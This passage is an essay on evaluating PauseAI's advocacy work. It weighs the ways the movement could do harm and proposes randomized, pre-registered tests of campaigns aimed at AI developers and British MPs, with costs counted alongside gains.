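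PauseAI has thought more than most groups about the harm it could do. Da Rui and Fournes list five ways their movement could do damage, including becoming associated with violence and drifting from its purpose, and they name a warning sign for each. One sign is press coverage that calls the group Luddite, or opposed to technology in general. A warning sign is useful only if someone tracks it, and they don't say how often the press has described the group this way.

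The hardest harm to measure is probably money and effort that would have done more good elsewhere. PauseAI responds that it tries to bring in donors who would not otherwise support AI safety. It could test this by asking each new donor what they would otherwise have done with the money, although they may give the answer they think the group wants.

Success can also do harm. Teles and Schmitt warn that an early victory may mobilize opponents, and that a modest law may let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. A group that counts SB 53 as a step towards a pause should consider whether the law has made the next step harder.

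### A design for the next campaign

Suppose six developers have each released a model without a safety report, and a small outside group wants to shame them into publishing one. The group can't campaign against all six at once, so it could pick three at random and leave the others alone for six months.

Before the campaign begins, the group would post a dated prediction where it can't edit the text unnoticed. For example, it might give a 50% chance that at least two of the three targeted companies will publish a report by 1 June if the campaign goes ahead, and a 25% chance if it doesn't. Both numbers matter because the difference between them is how much the campaigners think the campaign raises the chance.

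If exactly three of the six companies publish a report, and they are the three that the group targeted, that is fairly good evidence that the campaign worked, because a campaign with no effect would produce this result only one time in 20. If only two of the three were targeted, the result is almost no evidence, since a campaign with no effect would do at least that well half the time. Six companies are too few to reveal a moderate effect, so the group should also decide in advance which internal documents or dates would support its account, and ask former employees about them.

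Campaigns aimed at politicians can be tested on much larger samples. PauseAI UK could, for example, send volunteers to half of Britain's 650 MPs, again chosen by lot. If 15% of those MPs later signed a statement, compared with 8% of the rest, the gap would probably not be due to chance, though it easily could be with only 100 MPs in each group. PauseAI UK could then repeat the test with rallies outside some MPs' offices and polite meetings with others, which would be the first direct comparison of confrontation and persuasion on AI.

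An evaluator from outside the group should count a campaign's harms as carefully as its gains. The evaluator could ask members of the public who they think carried out the protest and how they view more moderate groups. An anonymous survey could ask employees at all six companies whether the campaign made them more or less willing to raise safety concerns at work. The evaluator should also count volunteers' hours, arrests, legal fees and donations against the campaign.

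Teles and Schmitt would object that good campaigners adapt, and that a fixed plan could keep them using a tactic that has stopped working. The Walton Family Foundation handled this problem by letting groups amend their targets through a formal process. An AI group could do the same by publishing each change with its date and reason, and leaving the original prediction in place.

A group that publishes its failures risks losing funding to rivals that don't publish theirs. Donors could reduce that risk by promising, before a campaign starts, to fund the next one even if the group's prediction turns out wrong, provided the group reports the result.
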